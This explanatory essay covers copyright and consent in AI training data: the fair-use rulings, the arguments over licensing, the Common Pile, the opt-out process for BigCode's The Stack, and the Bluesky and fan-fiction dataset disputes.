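Chhabria's opinion was much less favorable to developers than the result. On whether training on protected works without permission is illegal, he wrote that "in most cases the answer will likely be yes". Mass Law Blog describes his concern as "market dilution", in which a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never repeats their sentences. Meta won largely because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of this harm.

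The two rulings are a useful test of Delangue's distinction because both companies are commercial but only Meta had released its weights. Both companies won on the question of training itself. The judges cared about how the companies got the books and whether the models would hurt sales, and a non-profit with an open dataset could lose on either point.

These were rulings by trial courts, which don't bind other judges. A member of Congress also misread them at a later hearing that Issa chaired, suggesting that Anthropic had lost over training and that training for profit is therefore not fair use. ARL's *Library Copyright Alliance Testifies Against Pro Codes Act* points out that courts have not reached that conclusion. Congress was still examining the subject in June 2026, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI companies' use of creators' work "without consent or compensation", in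 the words of House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin's Opening Statement at Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Creators* (2026).

### The case for licensing

Publishers think developers should get permission. The Association of American Publishers (2023) told the Copyright Office that AI companies should have planned from the start for "licensing what you do not own", and that they had gambled on regulators letting them avoid it. It also argued that when companies train on works without paying, authors subsidise their own competition.

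The Copyright Alliance (2023), which represents copyright holders, challenged the legal argument that Hugging Face and other companies rely on. The Supreme Court had ruled that year for a photographer whose portrait of Prince was the basis for a print by Andy Warhol. The Alliance reads the decision as confirming that a transformative purpose doesn't settle fair use, or even its first factor. Alsup's and Chhabria's rulings are compatible with that reading, since both judges also considered harm to the market.

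Rights holders also have evidence that at least one large developer considered paying. Senator Amy Klobuchar cited court filings from the case against Meta in a question included in Pritt's *Written Answers to Questions for the Record* (2025). The company had talked to several firms about licensing books and research papers, then decided that licensing them would be "unreasonably expensive" and "incredibly slow". Klobuchar pointed out that Meta had made more than $60 billion in profit the year before.

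In comments two years later, the Copyright Alliance (2025) argued that licensing is also good for AI, because without it people would have less reason to write and research, and developers would have to train on more and more synthetic text. The incentive argument is plausible, but developers may use synthetic text even when human writing is available. According to the Copyright Office, Microsoft deliberately used human-written works as "seeds" for synthetic data when it trained its Phi-4 model.

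Developers reply that licensing at this scale is impractical. Microsoft told the Copyright Office that developers couldn't get enough data this way even when they know who owns a work, and Meta said that any fair royalty would be tiny because no single work matters much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a better argument, based on competition. It writes in Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* that getting permission for probably millions of works is daunting for the richest companies and "impossible for smaller competitors". *Tori Noble's Techdirt Profile* adds that large companies can use expensive licences to keep others out of the market.

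The competition argument is also the best reason to treat open research projects differently, because a volunteer group with no revenue can't pay what Meta can. It doesn't excuse Meta, so a rule could require large commercial developers to pay and exempt small non-commercial ones. The payment requirement would still have to apply whenever a company used a dataset that an exempt project had released.

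Licensing may also do less for creators than its supporters suggest. CREATe found that income from the new licensing deals "does not translate transparently into royalties for authors and performers". Publishers can support licensing because they expect to collect the fees, but a novelist would need to check her contract to see whether she gets a share.

### Training only on free text

Developers can avoid much of this dispute if they can build good models from works that anyone may use. In June 2025 Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester, Colin Raffel and colleagues, including staff at Hugging Face and EleutherAI, released the Common Pile to test this. It holds 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, such as research papers, computer code, old books, government documents and transcripts of online videos. The works are either in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share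 them for any purpose, including commercial use.

The team trained two language models on this text, each with 7 billion weights, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, trained on similar amounts of text. They did well on tests of knowledge and coding, but worse on some tests of everyday common sense, probably because the collection has little informal writing from blogs and forums.

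This is good evidence that a developer can build a useful small model without unlicensed books or news articles, but much weaker evidence about the largest models. The Llama models in the comparison came out in 2023 and are far behind today's best. Alibaba's Qwen3, a newer model of similar size, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and scored much higher. A developer would have to repeat the Common Pile's text many times to train on that much data.

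Even this approach depends on accurate licences. People sometimes post other people's work online under an open licence they have no right to grant, so the team left out some popular sources. The creators also don't get paid, and many chose an open licence years before anyone was training language models on their work.

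## Is an opt-out enough to count as consent?

The "opt-in/opt-out datasets" that Delangue mentioned to Congress follow two different rules. An opt-in rule lets a developer use only the work of people who have agreed, while an opt-out rule lets it use anyone's work until that person objects. Hugging Face's most extensive experience with opt-outs is with The Stack, a collection of source code for training models that write programs. BigCode, a research project that Hugging Face led with the software company ServiceNow, released the first version in October 2022.

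### Code with a licence and code without one

*The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the BigCode team downloaded 137 million repositories, or project folders, from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and used software to look for a licence in each one. The team kept code under "permissive" licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any reuse. It left out "copyleft" code, whose licences generally require modified versions to carry the same terms, because copyleft supporters had objected strongly to AI training. It also left out repositories in which the software found no licence, which made up more than 80% of the total.

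BigCode treated a permissive licence as partial evidence of consent. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues reason in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) that people who choose an open source licence usually want others to reuse their code. But many of them chose it before models could write code, so BigCode added a right to opt out.

The selection had faults. The team accepted a file if any repository containing it had a permissive licence, so a file that someone had wrongly copied into such a repository could get in. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a dataset that reuses part of The Stack, calls this kind of filter a heuristic that can't guarantee the status of each file. Hughes and colleagues write that they kept only licences with no attribution clause, because a code model can't reliably credit its sources. But MIT and Apache 2.0, the two licences the software found most often,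 require anyone who copies the code to keep its copyright notice. BigCode leaves that duty to whoever uses the dataset, and it released a search tool for checking whether a model's output matches code in The Stack.

Leaving out so much code made the models worse. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on Python code and gave them 164 programming problems, with 100 attempts at each. A model trained on permissively licensed code solved 37% of the problems, and one trained on code regardless of licence solved 44%. The first model still matched an OpenAI model of similar size.

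BigCode relaxed the rule for the second version. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* that they included files with no licence as well as permissively licensed ones, but still excluded copyleft code because they were unsure what its community wanted. Hugging Face's own code team released a third version in 2026 under the same rule. The original was 6.4 terabytes, while Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* puts the full collection at more than 110 terabytes from 224 million repositories.

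Critics object most strongly to the unlicensed code. A programmer who posts as scy found 91 of their own repositories in the second version, many of them without an open source licence, and pointed out that "no license" means no permission, which is the default in copyright law. The Stack therefore excludes code released under a copyleft licence but includes code whose author gave no permission at all. BigCode can't point to a licence as a sign of consent for the unlicensed code, so it has only the opt-out to rely on.

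### What happens after a request

A programmer types a GitHub username into the tool "Am I in The Stack?", which lists that user's repositories in the dataset. A link opens a removal request on GitHub, where logging in proves that the person owns the account. According to BigCode's *Datasets*, the project leaves the code out of the next version and keeps a record so that the code doesn't return. People who download The Stack must agree to use the newest permitted version.

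Opting out is easy for the programmer, but it can't remove every copy of the code. Other people may have copied it into their own repositories, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that these copies are hard to remove. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023, and BigCode relies on them to replace their old copies. As with FineWeb, removal also doesn't change models that have already been trained.

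The third version makes old copies a bigger problem. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* explains that the second supplied only identifiers, and users fetched the files from a separate archive. The third includes the files, so each download is a complete copy. The full collection may also contain passwords and email addresses, because Hugging Face removed detected personal details only from the smaller training set. But it also records every repository that contains an identical file, which Hugging Face could use to find exact copies of code that someone has asked it to remove.

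Few programmers have used the opt-out:

- By 31 October 2022, nine people had asked. They had 299 repositories, of which 138 were in the dataset, and BigCode removed those, according to *SantaCoder* (2023).
- Before BigCode trained its StarCoder model in 2023, 44 people had opted out.
- Before it trained StarCoder2, it removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations.
- By February 2026 the project's page for requests had 1,664 entries, according to ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats*.

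The StarCoder2 removals averaged about 17 repositories per account. At that rate, 1,664 requests would cover roughly 28,000 repositories, or one in 8,000 of those in the third version.

BigCode carried out the early requests, but its later record is mixed. It planned to update the dataset every three months, yet the cut-off dates for version 1.2 and for StarCoder2's training data were nine months apart. scy reported that 99.8% of requests were still marked "open", some from March 2023. That is weak evidence by itself, because BigCode could have removed the code without closing the requests. In *Legal issue(s)*, arborelia made a more specific complaint. The lookup tool showed that version 2.1 no longer contained this programmer's code, but Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, and BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on that older version, so the removal came too late to affect the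 model. For the third version, Hugging Face promises to apply opt-outs before each "patch release".

### Delangue's "middle ground"

Delangue apparently defended the opt-out in *Opt-out form*, a discussion on The Stack's page. A later commenter addresses the person who wrote the defence as "@clem", Delangue's username on the Hub. The replies are hard to date because the thread opens with a link to a removal form that BigCode used in its first months, but the later commenter counts more than 1,700 requests and so probably wrote in 2024 or after.

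The argument began when a programmer wrote that The Stack should have been opt-in and that code needed something like robots.txt, the file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid. Delangue replied that he saw The Stack as a "great practical middle ground". He wrote that it was big enough to train good models but "more transparent, open & consensual (thanks to opt-outs)" than the usual practice of copying GitHub in secret. He liked the idea of an opt-in dataset, asked whether anyone could lead the work, and said he was "happy to help".

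The programmer answered that he had never given permission. Delangue asked whether it would be better for companies to train on his code secretly, with no opt-out. The programmer called this a false dichotomy, since Hugging Face could have asked first.

Delangue's comparison with secret training is fair. Nobody can look up their code in a closed company's dataset, and even the later commenter who disputed the word "consensual" thought The Stack's design was far better than what many companies do privately. But the programmer was right that there was a third choice. Being less objectionable than secret training doesn't mean The Stack had the consent of the people whose code it used.

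Silence can count as agreement only if people know they are being asked. BigCode announced the StarCoder2 training run on X and updated its lookup tool, and a programmer who followed neither had no reason to object before the deadline. The tiny number of opt-out requests is therefore poor evidence that everyone else agreed.

BigCode did ask some people directly, in interviews and workshops with 50 participants in early 2023. Most felt neutral or positive about training on their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. This is useful evidence that many programmers don't mind, but the participants were mainly researchers, engineers and community managers in North America and Europe who had come to talk about data governance. Some were from the Alan Turing Institute, where one of the governance card's authors worked. Among people who did opt out, some wanted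 an opt-in rule or payment, some feared legal liability if a model's output was traced back to them, and some thought their code was too bad to learn from.

### Did an old licence already give permission?

The later commenter objected that although Apache 2.0 grants a copyright licence, research ethics requires informed consent, in which people understand the likely consequences of taking part. He argued that a licence written about 20 years ago couldn't inform anyone about language models, and suggested that Hugging Face help to design new licences.

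In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, programmers working on NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, argued over the same point after the dataset's third version came out. One contributor didn't want their work included. Another asked why they had contributed under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the software "without restriction", and said that people who write free software should expect their worst enemy to use it.

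For permissively licensed code, the second contributor has the better argument. Such a licence exists so that strangers can find uses the author never imagined, and a programmer who wants to approve each use can choose different terms. This reasoning doesn't apply to unlicensed code. Permissive licences do usually require copies to keep the copyright notice, and the first contributor replied that training strips it out. Whether a model copies enough of any one program for that condition to apply is a legal question the contributors couldn't settle.

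The NixOS case also exposes a problem with group projects. Only a repository's owner can opt out, so the objector had to ask the organisation to do it. Another contributor wanted models to train on the project because they would get better at its programming language. The project's steering committee will therefore overrule somebody whichever way it decides.

An opt-out can also fail to let a person accept one use of their work and refuse another. The programmer mcc wanted people to archive her code but not train models on it. She worried that if people removed their code from The Stack because of AI, it would also be missing from any future archive based on The Stack.

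### A million Bluesky posts

In November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, published a dataset of one million posts from the social network Bluesky. The posts were public, and anyone can collect such posts from Bluesky's live feed. In the dataset's description, he suggested using it for research on content moderation and conversation patterns, and ruled out using it for impersonation or to extract users' personal information.

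Users were furious that nobody had asked them. Van Strien soon removed the data and apologised, writing that his approach "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*, which quotes the apology, includes responses from van Strien and Bluesky but none from Delangue, so the apology is evidence of an employee's view, not of Delangue's.

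The objections to van Strien's dataset are still awkward for Delangue's position. Van Strien had documented the dataset and published it openly, which is what Delangue asks of developers, but people objected because they wanted a say beforehand. If collecting public posts without asking was a mistake, it is hard to see why collecting unlicensed code without asking was acceptable. The Stack did have a lookup tool and a removal process, and code is usually less personal than social media posts. Those differences reduce the harm, but the programmers still hadn't agreed to have their code included.

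The withdrawal also did little for users. Other people soon uploaded larger Bluesky collections to the Hub, including one of two million posts, partly to mock the protest. Bluesky said it couldn't enforce consent outside its own systems, just as websites can't make crawlers obey their robots.txt files. In March 2025 it proposed a setting that would let each user state whether outsiders may use their posts for generative AI, bulk datasets or archiving. The setting would address mcc's complaint about all-or-nothing choices, but only if the people collecting the data respected it.

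### Fan fiction on the Hub

Hugging Face built The Stack with its partners, and one of its employees built the Bluesky dataset. The company only hosts most datasets on the Hub and doesn't choose what goes into them. Creators usually depend on it to respond to complaints.

In spring 2025 an outside user uploaded to Hugging Face about 12.6 million stories and other works from Archive of Our Own, a non-profit fan fiction site. The uploader had collected publicly accessible works without asking their authors. The Organization for Transformative Works, which runs the site, sent Hugging Face a takedown notice under US copyright law, and the company disabled access to the dataset. The uploader filed a counter-notice disputing the claim and posted the collection on other sites.

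Hugging Face did what the law expects of a host. But takedown worked even less well here than opting out does for The Stack. Authors had no lookup tool, they learned about the dataset from news and social media, and the uploader had no agreement requiring later users to delete their copies. Authors could protect future stories by restricting them to registered users, but they would lose readers who don't have an account.

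Hugging Face could require uploaders to state where their data came from and what permission they had, though it would be unreasonable to expect the company to get consent from every author in every upload. These requirements are close to the questions Jernite wants all developers to answer. An uploader could lie, but a collection of millions of stories with no stated permission would be easy to check before it spread.

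### Who has to do the work?

The main ways of expressing consent differ in who must act, and in what happens to copies that already exist.

| Method | Who has to act | Existing copies |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out from a dataset | Each creator must find the dataset and object | The publisher can change the next version, but old downloads and trained models remain |
| Opt-in | The developer must find creators and ask | Nobody's work goes in without agreement, but a creator who later withdraws faces the same problem |
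| robots.txt | The website's owner must list the crawlers to block, and their operators must obey | No effect |
| Shared "do not train" registry | The creator registers once, and every developer must check | Depends on developers checking again before each training run |

Spawning, a company co-founded by the artist Holly Herndon, runs an opt-out registry that had more than 1.5 billion entries by late 2024. Creators who use it don't have to search for every new dataset, but developers can ignore it, as most advertisers ignored the "Do Not Track" signal in web browsers.

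robots.txt is much more widely used. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied 14,000 web domains that supply three large text datasets, including Google's C4. They found that in a single year, website owners had used robots.txt to put more than 5% of C4's text fully off limits to AI crawlers. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was more than 28%. Websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the text. Many owners had evidently objected in language that people can read and crawlers can't.

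Google built C4 in 2019, so these objections came years too late to keep the pages out of it. They also reflect the wishes of website owners, which may differ from those of the writers they publish. A novelist whose story appears on someone else's site can't edit its robots.txt file, and an owner who signs a licensing deal may allow crawlers that the novelist would rather block.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao report in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only about 9% of misinformation sites did so. A drawback of giving publishers control is therefore that developers who respect these signals will lose reliable news much faster than false news.

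Objections sent to the first collector also don't always reach later users of the data. Common Crawl (2025) published a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received because many people who used its data didn't know about them. It later marked the announcement as obsolete.

### The practical case for opting out

The best argument for opt-outs is that asking everyone is close to impossible. The Stack's third version covers 224 million repositories, and many of their owners have abandoned the accounts or changed their email addresses. People who answered would differ from those who didn't, so the dataset would probably lose old and obscure code first. An opt-in rule could also favour large platforms over volunteer projects, because platforms can put permission to train in their terms of service and get millions of users to accept it without reading it.

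The difficulty of asking permission is a weaker excuse when the developer has a usable alternative. The first version of BigCode's dataset left out unlicensed code, and models trained on it still matched comparable ones. Adding that code later made the dataset larger, but it also meant that people who had granted no rights had to opt out, instead of the developer having to ask them. Arborelia objected that copyright "is not an 'opt-out' system in the first place". That is too sweeping for the EU, which has a data mining exception, but the exception covers copying for analysis and doesn't give a dataset's publisher a general right to redistribute the files.

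An opt-out is a reasonable addition to a permissive licence, because the programmer has already invited reuse and can now refuse one kind. For unlicensed code, Hugging Face should ask first or leave it out. Some hosts have gone further for their users. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports that members of Codeberg, a non-profit alternative to GitHub, voted in July 2026 for a statement that the host won't use their code to train AI models. The promise binds only Codeberg, and an outsider can still copy any public project there.
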